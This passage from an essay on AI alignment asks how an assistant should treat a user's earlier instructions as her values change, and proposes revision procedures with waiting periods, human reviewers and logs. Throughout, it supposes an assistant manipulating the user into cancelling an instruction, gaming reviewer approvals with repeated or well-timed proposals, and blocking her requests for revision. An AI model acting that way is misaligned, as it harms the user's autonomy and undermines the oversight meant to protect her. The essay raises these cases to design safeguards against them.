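The assistant might itself have caused the change in Alice. Parfit describes several versions of the view that identity depends on psychological continuity. On the *narrow* version, the psychological links must have their normal causes. Someone's character can change radically through age, experience or their own efforts without breaking the continuity, but direct tampering with the brain that produces radical and unwanted changes breaks it. On the wider versions, the links can have any reliable cause, or any cause at all.

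An assistant's influence is hard to place on this scale. Conversation is a normal cause of change, but a system that has learned over years which remarks sway Alice may be closer to tampering. Parfit thought the choice between the versions mattered little, because continuity with an abnormal cause is about as good as ordinary survival. That may reassure someone wondering whether they will survive an operation, but it doesn't help a designer whose AI could choose what causes a person to change.

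Suppose the assistant would score better if Alice dropped her diet. The easiest way to get out of her instruction would be to change her only a little, by persuading her to cancel it while she remains competent and much the same person. Nobody would doubt that she is the one who gave the instruction. The ordinary rule about promises would let her release the assistant, and Dworkin and Jaworska would both respect her new decision. Theories of identity wouldn't protect her, because she wouldn't have changed enough for them to matter.

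A larger change could have the opposite effect. If the assistant changed Alice so much that she counted as a new self, Parfit's reasoning about the Russian implies that it would still be bound to the earlier Alice, because only she could have released it and she would be gone. On Dresser's first reply, however, the earlier Alice had no right to control a different person's life, so the assistant could ignore her diet. Both arguments treat the changed Alice as a new person, but Parfit's concerns who can cancel a promise, while Dresser's concerns who may decide how someone lives.

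The assistant might also damage Alice's mind. On Dworkin's view, this wouldn't help the assistant, because Alice would no longer be able to revise her earlier decision. Buchanan's position has the same result if the damage is so severe that no person remains. But if Alice could still value things, or simply enjoyed fast food, Jaworska's and Dresser's positions might favour letting her eat it. Those positions are meant to protect vulnerable patients, but an AI could exploit them by causing the vulnerability.

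Parfit notes that people can promise to help someone "and all of your later selves". If a developer made that commitment to Alice, the assistant couldn't stop serving her on the grounds that its original principal no longer existed. But the commitment only guarantees that the later Alice will be looked after. It doesn't determine whether the assistant should keep her on the diet.

Another safeguard would be a rule that the assistant can't treat a change it caused as permission to drop an instruction, just as a fraudster can't rely on a signature obtained by deceit. The changed Alice would still need its care, because she would suffer if it kept enforcing a diet she had come to hate. In Parfit's story, the wife feels obligated to two people. An assistant in her position that had caused the change would also have a conflict of interest, so someone who had not caused it should decide what happens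 to the instruction.

If this rule were applied strictly, Alice could hardly cancel anything without someone else's approval, because after twenty years the assistant would have had some part in almost every change in her. The rule would have to depend on how each change came about, as Ammann proposes, and counting the links between Alice at thirty and Alice at fifty can't show that.

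## Can a fixed starting point be revised by agreed procedures?

If an old instruction loses force only when a person changes in the right way, Alice could say in January which ways count. Her assistant would then have a *hybrid target*, a snapshot target that people may revise only by procedures set in advance. In June, it would refuse to order fast food unless she had changed the instruction by a procedure she had already agreed to. This is meant to protect her from manipulation without holding her to mistakes she made in January.

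### How a revision would work

Alice and the designers start by recording a baseline. It includes her rule against fast food, her reason for it (she is ill and wants to get well) and what she ranks highest (a long life). They then list the kinds of event that can reopen the baseline for revision. When one occurs, someone checks the proposed revision, and if it passes, the assistant works from the new version. The assistant also keeps the old version, with the date, the reason and its own part in the change, so that other people can later trace how the baseline changed.

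What happens to Alice's June request depends on what lies behind it:

| What happened | Check | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| New tests show that her illness has nothing to do with diet | Her doctor confirms the result | Drop the rule but keep her wish to be well |
| The assistant misread her, and she never minded an occasional burger | Compare her explanation with what she wrote in January | Reword the rule |
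| She is tired and hungry | None, because she listed cravings as something to ignore | None |
| She now ranks long dinners with friends above a long life | A waiting period, repeated confirmation and a talk with someone she trusts | Change the ranking, then see which rules still follow from it |

New facts and misreadings are fairly easy to handle, because the revision doesn't change what Alice cares about. But the assistant has to work out which history is true before it can choose a check, and Alice may sincerely say that her priorities have changed when she is hungry. A cautious design would wait until she had eaten and ask again.

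While a revision is pending, the assistant follows the January record. A two-week delay means Alice misses a few dinners, but if an old friend is in town for only one of those weeks, she misses the chance to see them. Waiting always favours the older values, so designers would need a faster procedure for urgent choices, at least where the harm is small.

### Choosing the checks

Alice's own meta-preferences are the natural source for these rules. In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed using them to combine a person's many conflicting wants into one utility function. The AI would collect the comparisons people make when they imagine different situations, and weight each by how strongly they feel about it. Meta-preferences would then raise or lower those weights. Suppose Alice's craving for a burger has a weight of 6 and her concern for her health has a weight of 5. Her wish to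 discount cravings might halve the craving's weight to 3, so her health concern would then outweigh it. Armstrong uses meta-preferences to build the target, and in a hybrid target they also govern how it may change.

People may not have enough preferences about how their values should change to settle a revision procedure. Alice may want to be open to new experiences and also to stick to her decisions, and may never have thought about whether her assistant's suggestions should be allowed to change her values. The assistant's designers then have to supply a default, so the procedure is partly their choice.

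A waiting period with repeated questions can filter out passing moods. In the kidney experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?*, people departed from their own more usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. Suppose Alice does so 20% of the time, at random. If the assistant acts on a single answer, it has a 20% chance of revising the record when nothing has changed. If it asks on three separate days and requires the same new answer each time, that chance falls to 0.8%. But if Alice really has changed and is just as unsteady, she would confirm the change all three times only 51% of the time. If she departs from her usual answer only 6% of the time, three questions give a 0.02% chance of a mistaken revision and an 83% chance of confirming a real change.

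These figures assume that each day's error is independent. A month of low spirits, or of daily remarks from the assistant, would shift all three answers in the same direction. A slow answer isn't a good sign of a settled view either. The kidney researchers found that slower answers were less steady, even after they allowed for how difficult the choice was.

Two weeks may also be too short, since the Hong Kong chatbot's effect on moral ratings lasted at least that long. The effect of AI persuasion on British policy attitudes had mostly faded after five to ten months, but few people would agree to wait ten months before changing what they eat.

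In a *self-binding contract*, a person identifies in advance a state they expect to distrust, rather than slowing every change. Some people with bipolar disorder sign directives asking doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time, and Dutch law recognises such directives. Gamblers can ban themselves from betting sites for a fixed period, such as six months, and cannot lift the ban early. Both arrangements are narrow. The directive applies only during mania, which a psychiatrist can recognise without deciding which of the patient's values are the real ones, and the gambling ban expires at the end of the fixed period.

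Alice's January request could follow the same pattern, covering only orders she places late in the evening and lapsing after a year unless she renewed it. An expiry date is an easy way to protect against lock-in, because it takes effect even if no one notices that the old rule has become a mistake. But the rule may lapse just when Alice needs it, and an assistant could end the rule just by discouraging her from renewing it.

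Alice could also name people to review a change. A sister who has known her for thirty years may notice that she has started using her assistant's phrases, or that she seems happier than she has been for years. But the sister may dislike Alice's new friends, and those friends have a stake in the dinners. The young Russian in Parfit's story gave this role only to his wife, so she had to decide by herself whether he was still the man she had made her promise to. With several reviewers, nobody would have to decide alone. Preferably, at least one of them would use a different assistant or none.

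Finally, the rules can limit the AI's part in a change. They might bar the assistant from bringing up the diet or interviewing Alice about a revision. They could also stop it from discussing food with her during the waiting period, so that any short-lived effect of their conversations has time to fade. The reviewers could check its log to see how often it had mentioned long dinners before she began to want them. These measures don't completely separate Alice's own change from the assistant's influence, but they are much easier to enforce than a ban on every change in which the assistant had some part.

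### Five conditions on changing a person

*Constructive Alignment* puts checks of this kind into the language of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within limits. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature. Here the changing system includes a person's preferences and beliefs, and the AI maximises its best estimate of the person's well-being over a whole period, using only policies that meet certain conditions:

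- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between layers of preference, which run from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. If D(t) measures how far the layers disagree at time t, the sum of γᵗD(t) over the period must stay within a tolerance. The factor γ, which is at most 1, lets designers give later conflict less weight.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person may be, at the end of the period, with the course that events took.
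- *Bounded influence* keeps the person's expected preferences close to where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the AI to increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape preferences. It does not apply to moral disagreement.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the AI to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

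Together, these conditions can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which no rule based only on their scores can do. Reflective endorsement allows both changes, since both people are glad afterwards. But epistemic integrity rules out Bob's change because conspiracy content gives him false beliefs. It can allow Diana's, since encouraging her to exercise need not mislead her. Bounded influence also allows the encouragement if the designers use a good human trainer as her baseline.

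In a harder case, Alice's craving for fast food conflicts with her commitment to her health. The assistant can reduce that conflict by helping her resist the craving or by talking her out of the commitment, and the measure of disagreement falls either way. The paper's aim is clearly the first, since it describes bringing practical choices into line with deeper commitments, but some of the measures it suggests treat choices and commitments alike. Reflective endorsement would not stop the assistant from talking her out of the commitment, because once Alice no longer cares about her health, she has little to regret. Bounded influence might, if the designers chose a strict enough limit.

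Nobody has tested the five conditions together. The paper presents them as a sketch, without an experiment or simulation, and leaves open how to divide preferences into layers. It calls the conditions "meta-preferences", although designers choose them and the person they protect may not share them. It also states some of them as limits on actual outcomes, which an AI can't know when it chooses a policy. A working version might instead require a 95% chance of staying within each limit. The nearest evidence comes from the simulated recommender system that was penalized for moving users away from their natural development, but that simulation tested only something like bounded influence.

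The paper's advice to match requirements to a system's influence seems sensible. For example, a recipe app that Alice opens once a month has little need for a review panel.

### Many small steps

Even good checks can fail if they look at only one revision at a time. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much Alice values company relative to health, and she starts at 10. Each version of her will accept a successor within 10 points of her own position, and each revision moves her up 8 points. After ten revisions she is at 90, 80 points from where she started, and every version of her has approved the next.

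The designers could add a rule that no revision may take the record more than 30 points from January:

| Revision | New position | Distance from the previous version | Distance from January | Allowed under both rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 26 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 34 | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| 4 | 42 | 8 | 32 | No |

The new rule stops the fourth revision. Alice could still take a smaller step to 40, but the assistant would then hold her there for good, so lock-in returns at 40 instead of 10. The assistant would block the next step whether it came from an advertiser or from a year of friendship and careful thought.

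Suppose the designers let Alice renew the baseline once a year. She can then move from 10 to 34 in the first year, to 58 in the second and to 82 in the third. The limit now slows her change, which gives her friends time to notice it, but no longer rules out any final position. Under any such procedure, designers must either let some series of permitted revisions reach a given position or forbid that position whatever the reasons for it.

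Agreed procedures can make the boundary less abrupt by requiring stricter checks as a person moves further from the starting point. Alice might approve the first 10 points of change alone, need a waiting period and one reviewer for up to 30 points, and need several reviewers and a year's delay beyond that. She could still change a great deal through serious reflection, but the reviewers would have considerable power over her.

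The log also helps to detect repeated changes in the same direction. If each step were equally likely to go either way, ten steps of 8 points would typically leave Alice about 25 points from where she began, ignoring the ends of the scale. Ten steps in the same direction would leave her 80 points away. That pattern suggests steady pressure, but it could also come from a person slowly discovering what friendship means to them, so it's a reason to call in a reviewer rather than refuse.

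*Constructive Alignment* describes part of bounded influence as a limit on the speed of change, but its formula caps how far a person can be at each moment from the baseline path, the one they would have followed without the AI. If Alice would have stayed at 10 without the AI and the cap is 10 points, the formula allows an 8-point step to 18 but rules out a second 8-point step to 26. Its advantage over a fixed limit is that the allowed range moves with the baseline. If Alice would have reached 40 through her friends alone, an assistant that kept her at 10 would violate the cap. But designers would have to know how she would have developed without the AI.

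### Who may revise the procedure?

Alice may come to think that the 30-point limit is too tight. Someone then has to decide whether to change it, and any rule for making that decision might itself need changing. Novikov (2022), in *Humanity as an entity*, considers this problem for an AI that serves all of humanity and has rules for combining and extrapolating people's values. If the AI may never change those rules, people are stuck with their first guess forever. Novikov would have it consult its model of human values about how people want it to resolve their conflicts, and consult the model again if the answer contains a conflict. He admits that the AI still needs some starting procedure, because otherwise it would never produce an answer. (The self-replacing procedure in coherent extrapolated volition depends on its starting point in the same way.)

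Novikov thinks this would protect the AI from groups that deliberately alter their own values to sway it, or from a "mind virus" that changes what most people want. People don't want an AI to follow values that someone has tampered with, so the AI would disregard such values. But this protection depends on when the AI asks people what they want. A thorough mind virus would also change people's views about tampering, and the infected population might tell the AI to follow their altered values. A hybrid target is better protected because it can apply the rules people chose before the infection, but the result then depends again on a date, the one when the procedure was fixed.

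Countries have faced this regress for centuries. In the United States, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose a constitutional amendment, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it. The article that sets out this procedure also contains an *entrenched clause*, which ordinary amendment can't change. Under this clause, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Some lawyers have suggested getting round this by first amending the article to remove the clause and then changing the Senate. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects its principles of human dignity and democracy, but its final article allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution.

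Alice might be tempted to take the two-stage route. On Monday she could ask to cut the waiting period from two weeks to nothing, which sounds like a change of settings, and on Tuesday she could order the burger without waiting. Changing the procedure should therefore have requirements at least as strict as those for the most demanding revision it controls. A few clauses might deserve stronger protection, such as that the assistant never chooses the reviewers and that Alice can always stop using the assistant. Making these clauses harder to change seems fairly safe, because they restrict the assistant and have almost no bearing on what Alice should value.

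The comparison with a constitution is also weaker because amendments have to get past many people with opposing interests, who are all alive to argue. Alice in June can speak for herself, while her January self depends on the record and whoever agreed to defend it. Mistakes in Alice's procedure are survivable, though, because she can telephone the restaurant herself if her assistant refuses. A society that gave a very powerful AI a badly drafted procedure might have no way around the AI's refusal.

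### The value of an approval

When revisions need approval, an AI may gain by getting them approved. Suppose the assistant earns 2 points a week under the January record, because Alice is hard to please about food, and would earn 5 under a revised one. If the designers always score it by the record in force, getting the revision approved with 40 weeks left gains it 120 points. If they score it by the January record throughout, it may lose points once it has to serve the new one, which gives it a reason to stop her from asking for the revision. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about riggable learning applies here, because a hybrid target lets people change the goal while the AI is working. An assistant that planned as if the record would never change would gain nothing from seeking approval or preventing requests, but training would have to produce such an assistant.

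The assistant could win approvals without deceiving anyone. It could raise a proposal just after a happy evening, describe the new rule as a small adjustment, or keep submitting slightly different versions. If reviewers wrongly approve 5% of bad revisions, and their errors are independent, at least one of 20 bad proposals gets through 64% of the time. Only Alice should be able to propose a revision, and the record should include refusals so that each reviewer knows about earlier failed proposals.

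### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies already give their models written guidance on influencing users. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, though it warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the document. The constitution treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but may need one if they have said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic also asks Claude not to foster reliance that goes against a person's genuine interests, exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign something has gone wrong.

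The standard of reflection depends on the person's endorsement, but it doesn't specify whether to consult them as they were before they came to rely on Claude or as they are afterwards. The question about disclosure is more useful here because Claude can ask it before influencing the person, and the answer doesn't depend on whether they are later grateful.

Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and says that by good values it does not mean a fixed set of correct ones. But it thinks clear rules make most sense where the consequences of error are severe, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Letting an AI decide for itself whether a user's changed values should now govern it could easily create such incentives. Anthropic's criteria therefore seem to favour a fixed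 procedure for revising a value target, even for a model that otherwise relies on judgement.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

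The passage closest to Alice's case is in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026). OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to more information or more time to think. Someone about to send an angry email might regret it, for example, and the model can point this out. But the choice remains the user's, and the model should not act on its prediction as if the user had already chosen.

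That rules out acting on an extrapolated wish without asking. The Spec also lets a model use memories of past conversations to understand what a user wants, but as Mowshowitz summarises it, this history should not override the details of a request. In June, an assistant following this guidance would probably remind Alice of what she said in January, then place the order if she still wanted it. It would treat her January request as evidence of her wishes but not as binding, which is close to serving an evolving target, with a chance to reconsider first.

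The passage protects Alice from an assistant that replaces her decision with a forecast, but it protects her less from one whose remarks have gradually shaped that decision over several months. The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, rule out using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. They cover deliberate campaigns better than gradual changes that nobody intended.

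The Spec also entrenches some rules more firmly than others. Users and developers cannot override its root-level rules, but users can explicitly override its user-level principles, and context alone can outweigh its guidelines. In the October revision, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, though it may make little practical difference. The change shows that OpenAI can revise root-level rules even though users and developers cannot override them. If Alice agreed a revision procedure with an assistant built on such a model, the company's next update could change that procedure without going through any of her checks.
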